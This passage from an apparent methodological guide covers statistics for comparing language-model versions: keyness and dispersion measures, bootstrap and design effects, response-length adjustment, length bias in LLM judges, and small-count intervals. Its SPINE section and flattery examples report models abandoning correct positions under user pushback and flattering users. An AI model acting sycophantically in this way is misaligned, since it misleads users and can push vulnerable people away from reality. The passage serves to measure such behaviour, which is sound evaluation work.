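| What the analyst compares | Inkling 2 Small | Other version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences, with G² | 316 | 75 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| Average occurrences per run, with a t-test | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.21 |
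| Runs that contain the word | 50 | 48 | 0.84 |

Inkling 2 Small swears in almost the same number of runs as the other version, but an analyst who used G² would report that it swears four times as much, with apparently overwhelming evidence.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In Vals AI's data, the word occurs on average at least 15 times as often per run on Terminal-Bench Science as on ProgramBench, but a larger share of runs contains it on ProgramBench.

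### Measures of dispersion

Corpus linguists have several measures of how evenly a word is spread over texts. The simplest is the number or share of texts that contain it. Juilland's D compares the counts in n texts of equal length:

D = 1 − (SD / mean) / √(n − 1)

SD is the standard deviation of the counts, with n as the divisor. D is 1 if every text has the same count and 0 if one text has all the occurrences.

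Gries's deviation of proportions, DP, also works for texts of different lengths. If text i makes up a share s_i of the corpus and contains a share v_i of the word's occurrences, then

DP = ½ × Σ |v_i − s_i|

DP is the share of a word's occurrences that would have to move to another text to make its distribution perfectly even. Unlike with D, 0 means perfectly even and higher values mean less even. The maximum is slightly below 1, and dividing DP by (1 − the smallest s_i) raises it to exactly 1.

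The first two rows below use an invented example by Sönning, in which each corpus has ten texts of 2,000 words. The last two rows show the extremes.

| Occurrences in each text | Total | Texts with the word | D | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target corpus: 0, 0, 4, 6, 6, 10, 18, 20, 30, 36 | 130 | 8 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reference corpus: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 6, 10 | 22 | 5 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
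| 13 in every text | 130 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| All 130 in one text | 130 | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

These measures work poorly for a word that most texts lack. If the runs of Inkling 2 Small were equally long, DP would be 0.98 with or without the two loops. Even 316 occurrences in 316 different runs would give a DP of 0.88, because the other 2,339 runs would still have none. Removing the loops does raise D, from 0.39 to about 0.8, but that value suggests a well-spread word, and fewer than 2% of the runs contain this one. For rare words, a report is more informative if it gives the number of texts containing the word and the share of occurrences from the one or two texts that use it most.

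### Putting dispersion into keyness

A common remedy is to drop words that occur in too few texts, say fewer than 5%. This removes "thalidomide", but the threshold is arbitrary and G² still overstates the evidence for the remaining words. *Simple maths for keywords* instead uses average reduced frequency, which discounts clustered occurrences. This measure equals the ordinary count for a word spread perfectly evenly through the corpus, and is little more than 1 for a word found only in one short text.

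Egbert and Biber, in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, object that the usual calculation of keyness ignores texts. Their method, text dispersion keyness, counts the texts in each corpus that do and do not contain a word, and calculates G² from these four counts. WordSmith Tools' *KeyWords* offers this as an option.

In Sönning's example, 8 of 10 target texts and 5 of 10 reference texts contain the word. For these counts, the four-cell formula gives a G² of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.155. Ordinary G², calculated from the word's 130 occurrences in the target texts and 22 in the reference texts, is 85.

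A loop can add only one text to the count, however often it repeats a word. But text dispersion keyness also ignores real differences in how often a text uses a word. If the old version wrote "absolutely" once per reply and the new one wrote it three times per reply, the method would show no change. It is also biased towards the corpus with longer texts, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word.

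Gries prefers to use several numbers for each word: its frequency in the target corpus, its association with that corpus, and its dispersion there compared with the reference corpus. For association and dispersion, Gries uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for dispersion is

KL = Σ v_i × log₂(v_i / s_i)

Texts without the word contribute nothing to the sum. The result is 0 for a word spread perfectly evenly and rises as the word becomes more concentrated. In Sönning's example it is 0.66 for the target corpus and 1.35 for the reference corpus, so the word is more evenly spread in the target corpus, where it is also more frequent. A word like "thalidomide" would have a high association but poor dispersion, and the analyst would see both.

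### Tests that use whole texts

Other tests keep the number of occurrences but treat each text as one observation. The analyst first calculates the word's relative frequency in every text. Welch's t-test then compares the two averages:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances between texts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. In Sönning's example, the averages are 13 and 2.2 occurrences per text, so t = 10.8 / 4.1 = 2.6 and the p-value is 0.025. A single extreme text raises both the average and the variance, which is why the p-value in the Inkling comparison above was as high as 0.21.

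The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ranks the texts from both corpora together by the word's relative frequency, then compares the two corpora's ranks. It gives a p-value of 0.022 for Sönning's example. An extreme text takes the top rank and has no further influence, so the test can point in the opposite direction from the totals. This can happen if one corpus has a single text full of the word and the other has many texts with one use each.

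The analyst can also shuffle whole texts between the two corpora thousands of times and count how often the shuffled corpora differ by at least as much as the real ones. The Fisher-Pitman test does this for average frequencies, and Mildenberger does it for almost any keyness score.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the texts already collected:

1. From the n texts of a corpus, draw n at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some texts will appear several times and others not at all.
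2. Do the same for the other corpus, and calculate the difference in frequency.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

If both versions answered the same prompts, the analyst should draw prompts instead and keep all the responses to each prompt together to preserve the pairing.

The bootstrap can also give an interval for a single corpus. For Inkling 2 Small, about 14% of the new samples would contain neither loop, while others would contain the asteroid run three or four times. The interval for the total is therefore roughly 60 to 760 occurrences, whereas it would be 281 to 351 if the occurrences were independent. The interval for the number of runs containing the word is proportionally much narrower, at about 36 to 64.

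However, the bootstrap can only resample the texts that were collected. If neither loop had happened, the interval for the total would have been about 50 to 100, with no indication that a single run could add 185.

### How reliable the tests are

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, compared six significance tests on British novels and short stories. They took the first 2,000 words of each text, randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, and repeated this 500 times. The groups differed only by chance, so a sound test should give a p-value of 0.05 or less in about 5% of the divisions, 0.5 or less in about 50%, and so on. They checked whether this held for each of 3,302 words.

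| Test | Words whose p-values failed the check |
|---|---|
| G² | 65% |
| Chi-square | 57.6% |
| Inter-arrival time, based on the gaps between occurrences | 16.3% |
| Welch's t-test | 4.8% |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap over texts | 3.6% |

These percentages show how many words had unreliable p-values, not how often a test wrongly reported a difference. G² failed even for some of the most frequent and most evenly spread words, while the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the bootstrap failed only for infrequent, poorly spread ones. Among words with 20 to 50 occurrences, G² failed for almost all, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test failed for nearly half, and the bootstrap did best.

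To confirm the cause, Lijffijt and colleagues assigned individual words, rather than whole texts, to the two groups, which broke up the clusters. G² then gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9% of the words.

They also compared fiction by men and women. The name "Matilda" occurred 408 times in men's texts and 169 times in women's, and G² gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 came from one text, whereas four texts by women contained the name, and the bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.78. The two tests also disagreed about "I". Men used it 17,482 times per million words and women 16,864, which was a significant difference under G², but the bootstrap's p-value was 0.52.

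Bestgen criticises this version of the bootstrap because it does not resample as if the two corpora came from the same population, which a significance test should do. Bestgen recommends the Wilcoxon and Fisher-Pitman tests, and also compared them with G² by using each test to find words that differed between British and American English. The tests were run on two corpora of a million words each, with a cut-off of 0.000001, and Bestgen then checked whether each difference had the same direction in two much larger corpora. The direction was the same for 81% of the 805 words flagged by G², all but one of the 122 flagged by the Wilcoxon test, and all but one of the 104 flagged by the Fisher-Pitman test. Among words that occurred in at least 5% of the texts, it was the same for 92% of those flagged by G² and all of those flagged by the other two tests.

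This comparison somewhat favours the stricter tests, because a shorter list contains only the clearest differences. With G², 654 words passed, more than five times as many as with the Wilcoxon test. An analyst who plans to check every candidate on new data might reasonably prefer the longer list, but the shorter lists are much safer for a published claim without such a check.

Sönning compared 32 keyness measures on the task of finding verbs typical of academic writing, using 100 pairs of small corpora, each with about 260 academic texts and 260 texts of fiction. Sönning ranked 700 verbs by each measure and counted how many of the 223 verbs on an established academic list came in the top 223. A random order would put 32% of them there.

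| Measure | Listed verbs in the top 223 (median) | Agreement between the 100 rankings (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | 75% | 0.93 |
| Difference in the share of texts with the word | 75% | 0.92 |
| G² | 48% | 0.81 |

The association measure that Gries proposed in 2021 scored only 30%, no better than a random order, although Gries meant it to be used with other measures. Sönning was surprised that some simple measures did better when calculated from corpus totals than from averages over texts. This is probably because a plain average gives a very short text as much weight as a long one, even though the frequency in a very short text is mostly chance. Chatbot replies vary a lot in length, so averages over replies could have the same problem.

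Sönning's results may not apply to version comparisons. The academic texts averaged about 5,000 words, far more than a typical chatbot reply. The compilers of the academic list had also used dispersion, which may have favoured measures that include it. The evidence against relying on G² alone is stronger, because it comes from three studies that used different methods.

### Several responses to each prompt

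Responses can cluster too. If an analyst collects ten responses to each prompt, those ten will resemble each other more than responses to different prompts. The design effect shows how much this increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the ratings of responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0, the prompt makes no difference to the ratings. If ρ is 1, all the responses to a prompt get the same rating, so nine of the ten are redundant.

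Suppose that an analyst has 200 prompts and ten responses to each. Half of the prompts lead to flattery 55% of the time and half only 5% of the time, for an overall rate of 30%. For a yes-or-no rating, ρ is the variance of the prompts' rates divided by p × (1 − p):

ρ = 0.25² / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.30

design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.30 = 3.7

The 2,000 responses then carry about as much information as 541 independent ones (2,000 / 3.7). The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 26.1% to 33.9%. If the analyst treated all the responses as independent, it would be 28.0% to 32.0%.

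Collecting 100 responses per prompt would raise the equivalent number only to about 650, and it could not exceed 200 / 0.30, or 667, with any number of responses. Using 2,000 different prompts once each would raise it to 2,000. But if the claim concerns only those 200 prompts, collecting more responses per prompt does help, because the choice of prompts is no longer a source of chance error.

When two versions answer the same prompts, the analyst can test the 200 per-prompt differences between the versions' rates without estimating ρ. Treating the responses as 2,000 separate pairs in McNemar's test would repeat the mistake of counting words as independent. The same applies to agents that attempt a task several times, as Inkling 2 Small apparently did on Terminal-Bench 4, where one listed run is labelled "run 3".

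### When concentration is the finding

Methods that reduce the influence of a few texts can hide something important. A reply as long as a novel matters more to a company that pays for every token than 48 runs with the occasional swear word do. Deleting the two loops as outliers would remove the most serious fault in the data.

But the number of swear words is a poor measure of the fault, which is that the model got stuck. A better report would count the 2 of 2,655 runs that fell into a loop containing the word separately from the 48 other runs that contained it. Vals AI's search would also have missed any loop without swearing. An analyst would have to search for repeated text of any kind to find out how often the model gets stuck. The analyst should choose any rule for excluding runs before seeing which version it favours, and apply it equally to both versions.

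Concentration is also worth reporting when the texts share a feature, as when two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from the Nerdy personality. The analyst can check whether a prompt contributes to the behaviour by running it again. If the asteroid task led to a loop in 5 of 20 new runs, the task would be part of the problem. If it led to none, the original loop might have been a rare accident that could have happened on many tasks.

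The harm from sycophancy may depend on how concentrated it is among users. Nine hundred flattering replies could mean one each for 900 people or 30 each for 30 people, and those 30 may be at greater risk of losing touch with reality. To make a claim about them, we need the number of flattering replies per user, which can't be worked out from the total or the share of replies.

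## Allowing for response length

New versions of a model often write longer or shorter responses than the previous version, and this alone can change how often a word or behaviour appears. The usual remedy is to divide the count by the amount of text, but for some behaviours this shows an apparent change when the behaviour hasn't changed.

### Per token, per response or per position

Suppose that the length of a response doubles from 300 tokens in the old version to 600 in the new one. In both versions, the phrase "it's worth noting" can appear anywhere and does so 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. If its occurrences are independent, the share of responses that contain it is

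share = 1 − e^(−rate × length)

This gives 14% (1 − e^(−0.15)) for the old version and 26% (1 − e^(−0.30)) for the new one. Both versions also open 20% of their responses with a compliment.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's worth noting", per 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| "It's worth noting", share of responses | 14% | 26% | Up 86% |
| Opening compliment, share of responses | 20% | 20% | None |
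| Opening compliment, per 1,000 tokens | 0.67 | 0.33 | Down 50% |

Although neither habit has changed, an analyst who counted everything per response would report that the phrase had become nearly twice as common, and one who counted everything per token would report that compliments had become half as common.

Analysts should divide the count of a behaviour by the number of opportunities for it to occur. Longer text gives a model more chances to use a favourite word, so word frequencies are usually reported per token. A greeting, a refusal or a closing offer of help normally occurs at most once per response, so its rate should be per response. If a behaviour belongs to one part of the response, a per-position rate is clearer, such as the share of first sentences that contain a compliment or a word's frequency within the first 100 tokens.

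Some words don't fit any of these exactly. A model might use "absolutely" often in its first sentence and occasionally afterwards, so the per-token rate falls as responses get longer and the per-response rate rises. One check is to divide the old version's responses into a shorter and a longer half and compare the word's counts. The per-token rate is suitable if responses that are twice as long contain twice as many occurrences, and the per-response rate is suitable if they contain the same number. The update cannot affect this check because it uses only the old version's responses.

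### Putting length into a regression

A regression can estimate how a count depends on length, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. For counts, a common form is

ln(expected count) = a + b × version + c × ln(length)

where "version" is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The ratio between the versions at equal length is e^b, and c describes how the count grows with length. If c is 1, doubling the length doubles the count. If c is 0, length makes no difference.

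Using log length as an offset fixes its coefficient, c, at 1 and so compares per-token rates. Leaving length out fixes c at 0 and compares per-response rates. Including log length as a covariate estimates c from the data.

Suppose that the old version pays 0.30 compliments per response at 300 tokens and the new one 0.45 at 600 tokens. The ratio between the versions is then

- with length left out: 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5, a rise of 50%
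- with length as an offset: 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, a fall of 25%
- with length as a covariate, if c turns out to be 0.5: 1.5 / √2 = 1.06, a rise of 6%

The estimate of c has to come from differences in length within each version. If every old response had 300 tokens and every new one 600, no calculation could separate the effect of version from that of length. Long responses also tend to answer different questions from short ones, so the best data for estimating c are several responses of different lengths to the same prompt. As before, compliments cluster, so a bootstrap over prompts gives safer standard errors than the regression's default.

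For yes-or-no measures, most analysts use logistic regression with log length as a covariate. An offset in that model would make the odds proportional to length, which is only approximately right. The version that matches the formula for shares above is

ln(−ln(1 − p)) = a + b × version + ln(length)

where p is the probability that a response contains the phrase. With the 14% and 26% from the table, it correctly gives b = 0, or no change.

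### Total change and change at equal length

If a company made the new version wordier on purpose, the extra length is part of what changed. A user who reads whole responses now meets 50% more compliments, whatever the reason. That is the total change. The change at equal length, 6% in the example, describes the model's style apart from its wordiness. The two are linked by the effect of length, which is a factor of √2, or 1.41:

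1.06 × 1.41 = 1.5

The update itself causes the longer responses, whereas a shift in the traffic mix would have a separate cause. Response length is therefore what statisticians call a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Holding it constant leaves out any effect the update has through length, which the total comparison includes.

Adjusting for length can even remove the behaviour under study. Suppose the old version compliments the user twice in 200 words, and the new version writes the same 200 words plus a 100-word paragraph that praises the user a third time. Both versions give 10 compliments per 1,000 words, even though the added paragraph is all flattery. The analyst should therefore report both figures. For a different comparison, the report might read, "The new version gives 50% more compliments per response. At equal length, the rise is 6%."

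An analyst can also run an experiment in which the responses have equal lengths, but asking the models for a certain length is not enough. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles in a tenth of each article's length. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for the best model to 7% for the worst. A program then counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model with the count until it fitted, which worked for 796 of the 800 summaries. The results of such an experiment may not hold for responses without a length limit, because a model that is short of space may drop its compliments first.

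### Vocabulary and length

Length is a particular problem for claims that a new version has a richer or poorer vocabulary. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) gives the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven tokens but five types, a ratio of 0.71. A text that contained the sentence twice would have 14 tokens and still five types, so its ratio would be 0.36. Ordinary texts repeat themselves less, but their ratio also falls as they get longer, because words like "the" recur and new words appear ever more slowly.

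*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that training on human preferences tends to lengthen a model's outputs. Measures that count distinct word sequences can make the trained model seem less varied than its base model simply because its outputs are longer.

Vocabulary comparisons need no correction for length when the shorter text has more different words. In a 2024 presidential debate, Kamala Harris used 1,238 different words in 5,676 tokens, and Donald Trump used 1,229 in 8,081. Length cannot explain Harris's larger vocabulary, because her text was shorter. When the longer text has more different words, the analyst needs a measure that compares the texts at equal length.

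| Measure | Method | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size extract | Count the types in the first 200 words, say, of each response | It ignores the rest, which may be written differently |
| Random samples (HD-D) | Average the type-token ratio over all possible samples of a fixed size, usually 42 words | A longer response may cover more topics, which raises its score |
| Moving window (MATTR) | Average the ratio over every stretch of, usually, 50 consecutive words | It misses repetition over longer distances, and words near the ends count less |
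| MTLD | Find the average number of words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72 | It is unstable for short texts |

Labbé and colleagues calculated how many different words (types) a random selection from one of Trump's debate performances would contain, and compared this with the number he had actually used by the same point. Midway through, the calculation was more than 10% too high. Words cluster by topic, so a random selection from the whole debate covers more topics than an unbroken passage of the same length. Their method assumes that part of the vocabulary, 27% in this case, arrives steadily as the topics change. They estimate that at Joe Biden's length in the same debate, Trump would have used 1,062 different words, 11% fewer than Biden's 1,193. Comparing their plain type-token ratios, 0.147 for Trump and 0.177 for Biden, would have given a gap of 17%.

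Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, nevertheless concludes that HD-D and the other measures that reduce texts to a common length solve the length problem. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of shortening. Bestgen's tests include shortening a text by taking every second, third or fourth word, which preserves its range of topics. A short chatbot reply probably covers fewer topics than a long one.

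Moving windows have a different weakness. A 50-word window will usually miss repetition between a response's introduction and its conclusion. In *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen shows that position also matters, because the first and last words of a text fall into only one window each. In an artificial text of 200 words, 48 occurred once and the rest were a single repeated word. Moving the block of 48 from one end to the middle raised the score from 0.176 to 0.338. With a 50-word window, only the two middle words of a 100-word chatbot reply would fall into the maximum of 50 windows.

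For MTLD, a program reads through the text until the type-token ratio drops to 0.72, then starts afresh. It does this forwards and backwards:

MTLD = ½ × (N / F₁ + N / F₂)

N is the number of words, and F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of stretches in each direction, with an incomplete last stretch counted as a fraction. For a 300-word response with four stretches forwards and five backwards, MTLD is ½ × (75 + 60) = 67.5. In *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, McCarthy and Jarvis (2010) found that only MTLD, of their measures, did not vary with length, though they advised researchers to use several. MTLD is unreliable for texts under 100 words, which include many chatbot replies, so *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of models that play patients with depression, leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient.

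Bestgen also found that all measures of this type depend on an arbitrary setting, such as the window size or the threshold of 0.72. A claim that one version has the richer vocabulary is therefore safer if it holds for several settings. Responses can also be ranked only against others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) does this with a table, built from 800,000 stories by two models, that shows whether a new story is among the most varied tenth for its word count. Such a table is valid only for similar kinds of text.

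### Judges and longer answers

Length can also influence ratings, but dividing a rating by the word count would make no sense. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead keeps the average output length equal during training, because its judge's scores cannot be reliably corrected for length afterwards.

By 2023, researchers had found that language models used as judges prefer longer answers, even more than people do. This mattered for AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 22.9% against its own normal answers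 when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The model term represents quality, and the instruction term allows for some tasks being harder than others. The length term depends on how much the two answers differ in length and levels off when the difference is large. The researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate. The range for the baseline model then narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation with rankings by human users rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07.

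The leaderboard included both the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version's answers were 17% shorter, and its win rate was 15.8%, compared with 22.1% for the March version. With length control, the June version's win rate was 30.2% and the March version's was 35.3%. The gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points, so length does not account for all of it.

The correction can also overrate answers that are bad because they are short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left only the good ones whole. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Restricting the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

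*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found a similar problem with honest answers. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline's in only 10.8% of cases. The judge's plain win rate was 16.0%, but its length-controlled win rate was 35.2%, much further from the human figure. When the baseline answers were of similar length, people preferred the concise answers in 29.6% of cases. Human win rates therefore also change when answers are compared at equal length, so a length-controlled win rate should not replace the plain one.

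Studies from 2026 disagree about how strong the bias still is. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of the comparisons in which the judges picked a winner, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The share fell to 57% after they equalised the lengths. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 medical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on a scale from 0 to 5. By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict.

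None of these figures separates length from quality. The medical study's criteria included completeness, which usually takes more words. The physicians' review, which could have shown whether the judges were right, was unfinished. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions for their judges. If the longer answers in their test were often more complete, a correlation so close to zero would be surprising even for unbiased judges.

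Adding filler is a better test, since padding gives a judge no good reason to change its verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges preferred padded answers, a Claude judge preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all of them mostly chose the complete one. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff padded the better of two answers. All five of their 2026 judges then rejected it too often, although they were instructed to ignore length, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding.

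A judge's preference for longer responses can also be compared with that of human raters. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges favoured the longer response more often than people did, by 4.7 percentage points on average. The difference ranged from 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to −2.0 for Phi-4-mini.

Length bias therefore persists, but its direction now depends on the judge. If a new version pads its responses, one judge might report an improvement and another a decline. Before comparing versions, the analyst can add filler to a sample of the old version's responses and check whether the judge's ratings change. Using the same judge for both versions does not cancel the bias, because their responses differ in length.

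### Conversation length

The number of turns in a conversation matters in much the same way, because each turn gives the model another chance to give in. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this over conversations of up to 25 turns, using 100 questions that contain a false assumption and 100 that rest on a stereotype. In one, the user believes that traffic lights detect cars by weight, when they actually sense the metal. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played a user who never changes their mind. It answered each reply with a new challenge, choosing from 24 tactics such as appeals to emotion or popular opinion.

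After every turn, a judge scored how firmly the tested model held the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, which the researchers call collapse, meant the model had asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. A collapse ended the conversation. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

| Model | False assumptions: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
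|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at every point in the table. But an analyst who tested Terra for 25 turns and Gemini for five would find collapse rates on the false assumptions of 65% for Terra and 51% for Gemini, and conclude that Terra was more sycophantic. An analyst could make the same mistake when comparing two versions of one model.

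These percentages are cumulative, so they can't fall as a conversation continues, and a rise doesn't show that a model is becoming easier to persuade. Of the 75 conversations about false assumptions in which Terra had not collapsed by the end of turn 5, 20 (27%) collapsed in the next five turns. In each later block of five turns, between 11% and 17% of the remaining conversations collapsed. The risk per turn fell, perhaps because the questions on which Terra was easiest to persuade had already dropped out. Comparing the risk among remaining conversations, block by block, shows whether a new version collapses sooner or was challenged more times.

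The collapse rate also includes questions that the model got wrong from the start. These made up at most 8% of the false assumptions for the four models in the table, but 37% for the small model Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Its collapse rate was 57% by turn 5, but it abandoned the correct position on only 20 (32%) of the 63 questions where it had started with that position. An update that improved a model's factual knowledge could therefore lower its collapse rate without making it any less likely to abandon a correct position. The base version of Olmo instead looked more consistent than it was, because it often repeated one fixed reply, which counted as maintaining the correct position if the reply contained it.

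The simulated user must also stay the same. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of the conversations about false assumptions when the user adapted to its replies, but in only 20% when the user followed a fixed script.

Quality rankings can also change with conversation length. Ansari and colleagues had their eight models act as doctors in conversations with a simulated patient, and cut off the same conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first after two turns and last after eight.

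In real traffic, the analyst can't set the number of turns, which may depend on the model's behaviour. Users push back when a model disagrees with them, so a firmer version may face more pushback per conversation. It could then give in at least once in a larger share of conversations, even if it is less likely to give in each time a user pushes back.

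## Judging rare words and rare behaviours

A percentage change does not show how many events lie behind it. The 175% rise in "goblin" that OpenAI reported could be a rise from 4 uses to 11 or from 400 to 1,100. Suppose both versions wrote the same amount of text and use the word at the same underlying rate. In the smaller case, each of the 15 uses is then as likely to come from one version as from the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4, in either direction, is

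p = 2 × (1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.12

The numbers in brackets count the ways the new version could have 11, 12, 13, 14 or all 15 of the uses. For counts of 400 and 1,100, the same calculation gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁰. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is 0.8 to 11.8 for the small counts and 2.5 to 3.1 for the large ones.

If the old version used a word 4 times, the new version would have to use it at least 13 times to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the old version never used it, 6 uses would be enough. These thresholds assume that the two corpora are the same size. If the new version's corpus were twice as large, the analyst would expect 10 of the 15 uses to come from it even if both versions used the word at the same rate, so 11 would be unremarkable.

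G² gives a p-value of 0.065 for 4 against 11, about half the exact value. Exact tests are conservative because counts are whole numbers, so a fair p-value probably lies between the two.

### Intervals for small counts

The exact 95% Poisson interval for a single count is the range of expected counts that fit the data reasonably well. At the lower limit, a count as high as the observed one or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, a count as low as the observed one or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. If a word is used 4 times, the interval runs from 1.1 to 10.2. In a corpus of 200,000 words, that is a rate of 20 per million, with an interval from 5 to 51. The calculation assumes that uses are independent, so if they cluster, the analyst should instead count the responses that contain the word.

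The share of responses with a behaviour needs a binomial interval. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which averages of many independent observations follow a normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of responses. If the behaviour never occurs in the sample, p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width, even though the analyst can't be certain that the behaviour is impossible.

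Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this formula works in small evaluations. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true rate, and checked how often each type of interval contained that rate. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did poorly. It doesn't help when the observed count is zero, because every resample of 198 zeros is also 198 zeros. When several questions belonged to one passage, the standard correction for such clusters also failed in small samples.

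These sizes are common because expert-written tests are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost about $2 million. Even a large benchmark yields small samples once an analyst splits it into sub-tasks.

They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. The Bayesian version starts from the assumption that all rates between 0 and 100% are equally plausible. After S events in n responses, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with the parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is its middle 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, is the binomial counterpart of the Poisson interval above. It is usually wider than necessary.

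| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 19 of 198 | 5.5% to 13.7% | 6.2% to 14.5% | 5.9% to 14.6% | 6.2% to 14.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but they simulated rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a rare behaviour, the number of events matters more than the number of responses. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 responses and an analyst collects 2,000, the analyst should expect two events and has a 14% chance of seeing none. The normal interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 86% of the time.

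### When nothing happened

Zero events still set a limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate at which this chance is still 5% is approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. Xiaomi's model MiMo V2.5 Pro, for example, did not swear in any of 198 runs on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. With 95% confidence, its rate under those conditions is at most 3 / 198, or 1.5%. (The Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 1.8% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

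Fisher's exact test compares two small shares. Suppose that 1 of 50 old responses and 7 of 50 new ones contain an insult. Holding the total at eight insulting responses, the test calculates the probability that at least seven of them would be among the new ones if all 100 responses were split at random into two groups of 50. That probability is 3.0%, or 5.9% if equally uneven splits in the other direction also count. The usual two-sided test for two proportions gives 2.7% for the same data, so the result passes the customary 5% cut-off on that test but not on the two-sided Fisher test. If both versions answered the same prompts, the exact form of McNemar's test is the better choice.

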